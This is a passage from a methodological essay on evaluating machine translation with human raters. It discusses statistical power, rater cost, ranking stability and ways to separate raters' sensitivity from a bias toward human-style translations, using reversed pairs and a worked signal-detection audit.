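independent ratings. In the data that Wei and colleagues examined, σ was between 26 and 29 points on a scale of 100. With a σ of 26:

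| True difference | Ratings per translation |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 425 |
| 3 points | 1,180 |
| 2 points | 2,650 |
| 1 point | 10,600 |

At this spread, it would take more than 42,000 ratings per translation to confirm a difference of half a point, like the one between Combo-6 and the human translation in 2018.

Wei and colleagues also looked back at 4,004 comparisons from Microsoft's internal evaluations, with about 600 ratings per system. For each language pair, they found the score difference above which 95 percent of comparisons were significant. This threshold ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points in the ten most common pairs. They conclude that such evaluations reliably detect differences of 2 to 3 points.

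This is somewhat optimistic, because they sorted the comparisons by each study's observed difference, not the true one. If the true difference is exactly at the threshold, the observed one will fall below it about half the time. With 600 ratings and a σ of 26, an observed difference of 2.9 points is significant, but the true difference has to be 4.2 points for the test to have 80 percent power. Either way, most of the budget went to comparisons that had little chance of reaching significance. In six of the ten language pairs, the median difference was 1.2 points or less.

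Their simulation gives much lower requirements than the formula, between 2,184 and 3,434 ratings in total to detect a difference of 1 point. It assumes that most scores lie near the top of the scale, with a long tail of bad ones. A rank-based test can detect small shifts in such scores more easily than a comparison of averages. Wei and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound.

Paired tests and testing in stages can both reduce the number of ratings needed for a given power. If the same raters score both translations of each segment, a paired test removes the effects of segment difficulty and rater strictness. When the two scores correlate at 0.5, this halves the number of ratings needed. Wei and colleagues propose testing in stages. For example, a researcher plans three looks at the data and, at each one, stops and reports a difference if p is below 0.0221 or gives up if p is above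 0.5. The threshold of 0.0221 is stricter than 0.05 because every look is another chance of a false positive. In their simulations, 990 ratings collected in stages had the same average power as 1,200 collected at once.

### Power per hour

Protocols also differ in how long each rating takes, so a fair comparison should account for rater time. The number of ratings a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio between the difference being measured and the noise. A protocol that takes four times as long per rating therefore has to double that ratio to require the same total rater time. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per segment as DA+SQM. At ten times the cost, its ratio would have to be 3.2 times as high for the study to cost the same.

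The 2018 shares allow a rough calculation for sentences and documents. The hours below assume one minute per sentence and seven per document, which is about what Castilho's translators took, and they include ties:

| Condition | Human share | Ratings for 80% power | Rater hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, sentences | 61.6% | 173 | 3 |
| Fluency, documents | 69.2% | 71 | 8 |
| Adequacy, sentences | 45.5% | none would suffice | – |
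| Adequacy, documents | 58.4% | 309 | 36 |

For fluency, rating documents is more sensitive per rating, but rating sentences recovers the same order in about a third of the time. For adequacy, only document ratings work, because the better translation wins less than half of the sentence ratings and collecting more of them can't fix that. The exact hours are unreliable, since the times come from a different task and the shares of ratings won are uncertain. The time saved by rating sentences for fluency is large enough that the advantage would probably hold with better data.

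In Popov and colleagues' study, professional translators rated English–Russian texts with a slow protocol called RATE. They took 2.6 times as long per segment as the study's ESA raters and spread the average scores of seven translations 1.2 times as widely. If both groups' scores were equally noisy, the wider spread would cut the number of ratings needed by about 30 percent, and RATE would take 1.8 times the hours to detect the same difference. Popov and colleagues say the translators also earned twice the hourly wage, so RATE would cost about 3.6 times as much. Slower raters may well be less noisy, which would reduce both the hours and the cost, but the study doesn't report the noise, which is needed to show that one protocol is more efficient than another.

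### Would the ranking repeat?

Power calculations cover one comparison at a time, but WMT ranks a dozen or more systems at once. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* which study designs give a ranking that a second study would confirm.

Researchers collected nearly 140,000 MQM segment ratings of WMT 2022 translations from English into German and Chinese. Three professional translators rated every translation of each of 181 documents. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, which let them compare study designs without paying for new ratings.

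Riley and colleagues' measure, stable ranking probability, is the share of ordered pairs of simulated studies in which every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, even if it is not significant there. They chose this strict rule because correlations between rankings depend mostly on the easy cases, where nearly every study finds the same winner.

How translations were assigned to raters mattered most. For English to German, stability was roughly twice as high when one rater judged all the translations of a document as when assignment was unrestricted. Giving each rater an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less, because it evens out a rater's general strictness but not a dislike of a particular text or style.

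Converting ratings to z-scores made rankings more stable, though often only slightly if the assignment was already good. The gain was much larger when some systems happened to get more of the lenient raters. For English to Chinese, z-scores could make up for unrestricted assignment.

The evidence on how evenly to divide the work among raters is mixed. Rankings were more stable with equal workloads for German, but with very unequal workloads for Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this to an unusual pattern in the Chinese ratings. Pairs of Chinese raters agreed less than pairs of German raters on the ranking within single documents (a Kendall's tau of 0.29 against 0.40), but more on the overall ranking (0.85 against 0.69). The researchers still recommend equal workloads, along with better training to reduce disagreement about single documents. Equal workloads are sensible because they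 keep a study from depending on one person's taste, but only one of the two data sets supports them.

With a fixed budget, one rating for each of n documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings for each of n/2 documents. The design effect is another reason to spread ratings over more documents. Some double ratings are still useful, because without them nobody can separate rater noise from real differences between translations.

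For its 2026 campaign, WMT planned to give weaker systems progressively fewer ratings, which saves money for comparing top systems that are close in quality. This is less useful for testing a protocol. The same raters need to rate both the human and the machine translation of every text, so that differences between texts can't explain a difference in ratings.

### Agreement, stability and clusters

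Testing a protocol against a known ordering is a lot of work, and many studies instead report that raters agree more, that the ranking is more stable, or that it splits into more significance clusters. None of these measures depends on which translation is better, although all three often improve when a protocol becomes more sensitive. In the ratings that Toral and colleagues collected, for example, the professional translators agreed more with each other and also saw a wider gap between human and machine translation.

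Raters agree more whenever they share a rule, whether the rule is good or bad. If the instructions told everyone to deduct 20 points for any sentence that departs from the source's word order, raters would agree closely but give good translators low scores. Agreement measures such as kappa and alpha also depend on which translations are rated. Adding one terrible system to the set usually raises these measures, even though the raters are no better at judging the other translations.

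Stability has the same weakness. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for ranking AI systems, calls an evaluation perfectly stable if its ranking stays the same when only some of the raters are counted. Zouhar and colleagues compared rankings from part of their ratings with the ranking from all of them. Stability was 0.80 with one translation on the screen and 0.81 with three, but the human translation came fifth in the first ranking and third in the second, so at least one ranking misplaced it. In their smaller experiment, with four translations and different raters, stability was 0.96, probably in part because those translations were further apart.

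Riley and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the variance of a ranking could bias it away from the true one. In their English–German ratings, the human reference had an error score of 0.98 and the best machine 0.81, so the machine ranked higher. If the human translation was in fact better, a more stable design would produce that wrong ranking more consistently.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a human translation deserves 80 points and a machine translation 78, but raters deduct 5 points from the human one because its wording is free. The averages will tend towards 75 and 78. With a σ of 26 and independent ratings:

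| Ratings per translation | Machine comes first | Two studies give the same order | Machine significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 67% | 13% |
| 1,200 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 81% |

The larger study is more stable and much more likely to put the two translations in separate clusters, but it is almost certain to rank them in the wrong order.

Cluster counts need particular care because they grow with the number of ratings, and also when researchers treat repeated ratings of the same texts as independent. Popov and colleagues give them for three sets of ratings of the same eight English–Russian translations:

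| Scoring | WMT's raters, ESA | The study's raters, ESA | Professional translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Weighted errors | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Both groups rated the same texts, so the slower raters separated the translations better per segment. More ratings from WMT's raters might have narrowed the gap, but perhaps not by much, since using the full WMT data set added only one cluster.

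Even when the test separates eight translations into eight clusters, their order can depend on how they are scored. The human translation that ranked first by overall score was third by weighted errors, in its own cluster below Claude 3.5, although their averages were close, at 9.38 and 9.27. The rank-sum test can separate translations with such close averages because it compares the ranks of individual scores. When Popov and colleagues instead added up the severity grades from the same translators, the human translation, Claude 3.5 and Dubformer's system shared the top cluster.

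## Telling sensitivity from bias

Unlike measuring agreement or stability, testing a protocol against a known ordering gives a result that depends on which translation is better. But if the human translation is better in every pair, raters can do well by preferring whatever looks human. A researcher who tries several protocols and keeps the one with the widest gap between human and machine scores may therefore choose the one that most favours human style.

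This objection applies to some influential advice. In 2020 Läubli and colleagues examined the choice of raters, the amount of context and the quality of the human translations. In each case, the changes they believed would strengthen the evaluation also made the human translation look better. They recommend whole documents because these increase the gap between human and machine, and they recommend rating fluency partly because raters prefer the human translation more strongly when judging fluency. There are independent reasons for both recommendations. For example, raters need to see more than one sentence to notice that a festival's name changes between sentences. The wider gap adds little to those reasons, because a protocol biased towards human translation would produce it too.

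### How the human translation can win for the wrong reason

Raters may mark a translation down because they think a machine wrote it. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare published English translations of French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by AI agents. Two readers read both versions of each 8,000-word excerpt, then compared them again in passages of about 300 words. Twelve of the 15 said afterwards that they had expected the machine translation to be worse or easier to spot.

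After reading both versions of an excerpt, readers identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 cases, about as often as by guessing. Yet in 28 of the 30 they believed the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the machine translation.

Readers' beliefs about a translation's origin and their preferences are so closely linked here that one probably influenced the other, but the figures don't show which influenced which. Some readers seem to have inferred the origin from the quality, taking the human translation for the machine's because they found it "flat" or "mechanical". Others relied on supposed signs of AI. One preferred the human translation but took its em-dashes as evidence that a machine had written it.

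Expectations can help human translations only if raters can identify them. If these readers had always chosen the version they believed to be human, the human translation would have won 17 of 30 comparisons, or 57 percent. It won 19 of 30 excerpts (63 percent) and 522 of 772 short passages (68 percent). So belief probably doesn't explain the whole preference, although readers may have changed their minds about which version was human once they saw the passages side by side.

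*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a study of simultaneous interpreting between English and Chinese, reports that machine output was easier to recognise when the speech was unplanned. If raters are biased against machines, this could exaggerate the difference between planned and unplanned speech. Similarly, in translation, if a whole document gives raters more clues that a machine wrote it, the human lead may grow even though raters judge quality no better. Ferstler and colleagues' readers were still close to chance after about 30 pages, but professional translators with the source text might do better, especially with the more literal output of 2018.

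Raters can also prefer human style without wondering who wrote the text. Human translators often depart from the source's wording more than machines do, so a rater who likes free translation will tend to rate their work higher, even where it has lost something from the source.

Other raters may have the opposite bias, a preference for literal translation, which Freitag and colleagues suspect in crowd workers. The researchers expect error marking to reduce this bias because raters have to point to an actual error. But the student who marked "monsters" as an inaccurate translation of "griffins" shows that this doesn't always work.

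Comparing translations with a reference can also put a human translator at a disadvantage. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examines a claim of parity for German to English at WMT 2019. Raters had judged a human translation and a Facebook system's output separately, each against a second human translation that served as the reference. The two sets of ratings did not differ significantly, but the human translation may have lost points simply for differing from the reference.

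A bias towards literal text hides a real human advantage, so a protocol that removes this bias should widen the gap between human and machine ratings. Adding a bias towards human style will also widen the gap, so its size doesn't show which of the two a protocol has done.

### Known groups in psychological testing

Psychologists have a similar problem when they check whether a test measures what they want it to. One common method, known-groups validation, is to give the test to groups that ought to differ. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a questionnaire on attitudes to the church. Its developers showed that church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. Finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire.

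Finding the expected difference is weaker evidence, because the groups usually differ in several ways. A supposed arithmetic test that really measured height would still separate ten-year-olds from five-year-olds. Human and machine translations differ in vocabulary, punctuation and closeness to the source as well as in quality, and raters could be responding to any of these.

A test can separate two groups too well. Cronbach and Meehl expect the attitudes of churchgoers and non-churchgoers to overlap, since some people attend church without much enthusiasm and others stay away despite a good opinion of it. A questionnaire that separated the groups perfectly would partly be measuring attendance. Similarly, if raters chose the human version in nearly every pair of competent translations, they might be identifying the translator instead of judging quality. Human and machine translations normally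 overlap somewhat in quality. Ferstler and colleagues' readers preferred the machine's version of about a third of the short passages, and for one novel, *Hooked*, they preferred it 88 percent of the time.

When a test fails to separate groups as predicted, Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the intended quality, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. Similarly, if raters see no difference between two translations, the protocol may be insensitive, the assumed ranking of the translations may be wrong, or the study may have had too few ratings.

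*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a later guide for health and social research, lists known groups as only one of four indicators of validity. Another is discriminant validity, meaning that a test is not simply measuring something else. A set of pairs in which the human translation is always better can't provide evidence of discriminant validity, because quality can't be separated from human origin.

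A test can eventually become more trustworthy than the standard that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the Binet intelligence scale gained acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgments. Psychologists later trusted the scale enough to believe an IQ score of 135 even when three teachers complained that the child was stupid. The same could happen with translation protocols. The assumption that humans translate better supported the use of whole documents in 2018, but a protocol that has since passed many other tests deserves some trust when it ranks machine translation above human translation. Those tests need to be varied, because another ten pairs in which the human translation is better would add little.

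### Blinding and its limits

The simplest precaution is to hide where each translation came from and shuffle the order. Freitag and colleagues showed each rater the documents and translations in a different random order, and Läubli and colleagues also randomised which translation appeared on the left. Ferstler and colleagues standardised features such as quotation marks that might reveal a translation's source and, for each book, had one reader start with the human version and the other with the machine's.

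None of this hides the style of the translation, so raters can still guess its origin. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, tried to make the guess irrelevant by telling ten translators at an insurance company that every segment in their documents was machine translation, although half were human translations. They worried that translators who knew about the mixture would try to guess the origin of each segment, partly because many fear that machines will replace them. They also thought translators might judge machine output more harshly because they tend to have a lower opinion of it.

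The translators corrected errors in the segments. All the texts were originally in German:

| Target language | Human segments corrected | Machine segments corrected |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 25% |
| French | 28% | 38% |
| Italian | 27% | 20% |

The differences were significant for English and French but not for Italian. Since the translators believed that a machine had written everything, a dislike of machines can't easily explain the human advantage in English and French. But the study had no group that knew the truth, so it doesn't show how much the cover story changed the ratings.

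Mixing the segments also made the terminology inconsistent. In the French text, the machine translated the German word for a sole proprietorship as *entreprise individuelle*, while the human translator used *raison individuelle*. The first three instances came from the machine. When the human version appeared in the fourth, the rater marked it as an error and asked for consistency. The company's terminology list used the machine's term, so the mark was correct. But if the list had not covered the term, the rater would probably still have marked whichever translation came second, even if each translator had been consistent. Using the same cover story with unmixed documents would avoid this problem.

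A researcher can measure the effect of expectations by showing the same translation to two groups, telling one that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check for psychological tests, in which people are told to answer truthfully one time and to impress an employer the other. If the scores change a lot, they reflect more than the person's usual character.

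Asking raters which translations they thought came from a machine is also useful, but only after they have finished rating. Ferstler and colleagues asked after each excerpt, before readers had compared the two versions, which may have encouraged readers to look for clues.

Duplicate items, like those Zouhar and colleagues used to check raters' consistency, are less useful for telling sensitivity from bias. Putting the same translation on both sides of a paired comparison would reveal a preference for the left or right, but duplicates can't reveal a preference for human style because both copies have the same style.

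### Equal and reversed pairs

A researcher can look for such a preference using pairs in which a human and a machine translation are equally good. Unbiased raters should choose each about half the time. But it is hard to be sure that two translations are equally good, because experts who see no difference may have missed one.

When raters compare two human translations, a preference for humans over machines cannot affect their choice. In the 2020 study by Läubli and colleagues, raters preferred the first human translation to the heavily edited one on adequacy in 63.4 percent of untied sentence ratings and 70.3 percent of untied document ratings. The increase could be due to chance (z ≈ 1.6, p ≈ 0.11), but it is what one would expect if seeing whole documents made raters more sensitive.

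The comparisons with the machine translation also make a general preference for human translation a less likely explanation of the 2018 adequacy result. If seeing whole documents just made raters favour human translators, both human translations should have gained on the machine translation. For adequacy, the first human translation gained 13 percentage points, but the edited one lost 2.5. These two changes differ by about 2.2 standard errors if the ratings are independent, and by less if they are not. For fluency, both human translations gained, by 8 and 3 points, which could reflect either sensitivity or bias.

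The most useful check is a set of reversed pairs, in which the machine translation is better. Raters who recognise quality will tend to choose the machine's version, while raters who like human style will still choose the human's. Suitable pairs are no longer rare, judging by the 2024 error scores that Kim and colleagues collected. Reversed pairs also occur within texts where the human translation is better overall, such as sentences where the translator left out something the machine kept.

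Researchers need evidence that the machine translation is better, and that evidence must be independent of the raters being tested. *Hooked* is a possible test case because both readers consistently preferred the machine's version, but those preferences can't be used both to establish that the machine's version is better and to show that the readers judge quality correctly.

The reversed pairs should also match the ordinary ones in text length, genre and the size of the quality difference. If the human translation usually has two fewer major errors in the ordinary pairs, the machine translation should have about two fewer in the reversed pairs. Otherwise raters may do worse on the reversed pairs simply because the differences are smaller.

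### An invented audit

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose raters compare the same ordinary and reversed pairs of human and machine translations under two protocols, A and B, and experts have matched the size of the differences.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Human wins when the human translation is better | 58% | 70% |
| Human wins when the machine translation is better | 42% | 55% |
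| Average accuracy | 58% | 57.5% |

Judged by the first row alone, B looks much better than A. Its 70 percent corresponds to a d′ of 0.74, compared with 0.29 for A. But in the reversed pairs, B's raters are right only 45 percent of the time. Their average accuracy is (70 + 45)/2 = 57.5 percent, practically the same as A's.

To separate sensitivity from bias, we can add a constant b to the impression that every human translation makes. The human translation then wins with probability

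Φ((b + d′)/√2) when it is better, and Φ((b − d′)/√2) when it is worse.

If z₁ and z₂ are the values of Φ⁻¹ for the two human shares, solving these equations gives

d′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

For B, z₁ is 0.524 and z₂ is 0.126, so d′ is 0.28 and b is 0.46. For A, z₁ is 0.202 and z₂ is −0.202, so d′ is 0.29 and b is 0. B's raters are no better than A's at recognising quality, but they choose human translations more often. On pairs of equal quality, they would choose the human translation with probability Φ(0.46/√2), or about 63 percent of the time.

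A real protocol could easily increase both sensitivity and bias. If the human translation won 75 percent of the ordinary pairs and 40 percent of the reversed ones, d′ would be 0.66, more than twice A's, but raters would still choose the human translation in about 58 percent of equal pairs. A researcher might reasonably prefer such a protocol to A for comparing machine translations with each other, where a preference for human translators does less harm, but it would be a poor choice for testing human parity.

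A bias as large as B's is fairly easy to detect. With 400 independent untied choices for each kind of pair under each protocol, it would be more than seven standard errors from zero. Showing that the protocols are equally accurate takes more ratings. With the same number of choices, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in average accuracy would run from about 5 points in A's favour to 4 in B's.

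The audit also depends on the judgement of the experts who chose the pairs. If they undervalued all the human translations, those translations could be much better than the machine ones in the ordinary pairs and slightly better even in the "reversed" pairs. In that case, B's raters would be unbiased and A's would be favouring machines. This could happen if the experts judged single sentences and missed inconsistencies that B's raters could see in whole documents. The experts therefore need at least as much context as the raters.

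The comparison of sensitivity is less affected if the experts were wrong about where the two translations were equal. The human share falls by 16 points from the ordinary pairs to the reversed ones under A and by 15 under B, so raters still respond about equally to the change in relative quality under both protocols.

### What to check after each result

| Result | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
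| Right order: raters prefer the better translation | Sensitivity, a taste for human style, or expectations about machines | Add equal and reversed pairs |
| No difference: raters have no clear preference | Too few ratings, missing context, careless or inexperienced raters, a bias that cancels the difference, or translations that really are equal | Calculate the power, then try an easier pair |
| Wrong order: raters prefer the worse translation | A taste for literal text, comparison with a reference, attention to a different quality, or a mistake in the known ordering | Have other experts mark errors in both translations, and ask raters about accuracy and fluency separately |
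| False difference: raters prefer one of two equal translations | A preference for a style or position, repeated ratings treated as independent, or a pair that was not equal | Swap the positions, compare two human translations, and recalculate the confidence interval by document |

When ratings show no difference between two translations, having the raters judge an easier pair helps explain why. If they miss a serious mistranslation, collecting more ratings of the difficult pair would probably waste money, and the researcher should instead examine the raters and the amount of context they were given. If they notice the serious error but not the subtler one, more ratings may be enough.

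Raters who seem to choose the wrong translation may be judging a different quality from the one the researcher had in mind. The professional translators who used RATE ranked the human translation first for fluency and third for accuracy. If a researcher had based the known ordering on accuracy but asked which translation was better overall, raters who valued fluency more could have put the human translation first. This would look like a bias towards human translation, even if they had judged both qualities correctly.

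The same problem can arise when both translations are human. In the 2020 study, raters judged the first human translation significantly better than the edited one on adequacy but not on fluency, so someone who knew only that the first was "better" might count the fluency raters as wrong.

Researchers therefore need to know which translation is more accurate and which is more fluent, and they need to ask raters about each quality separately. If the study requires an overall verdict, researchers can use pairs in which the same translation is better on both counts. These pairs can show whether raters recognise the better translation, but not how they weigh a fluent mistranslation against a clumsy but accurate translation. Testing that requires pairs in which one translation is more accurate and the other more fluent, and researchers have to decide beforehand which quality should count for more.
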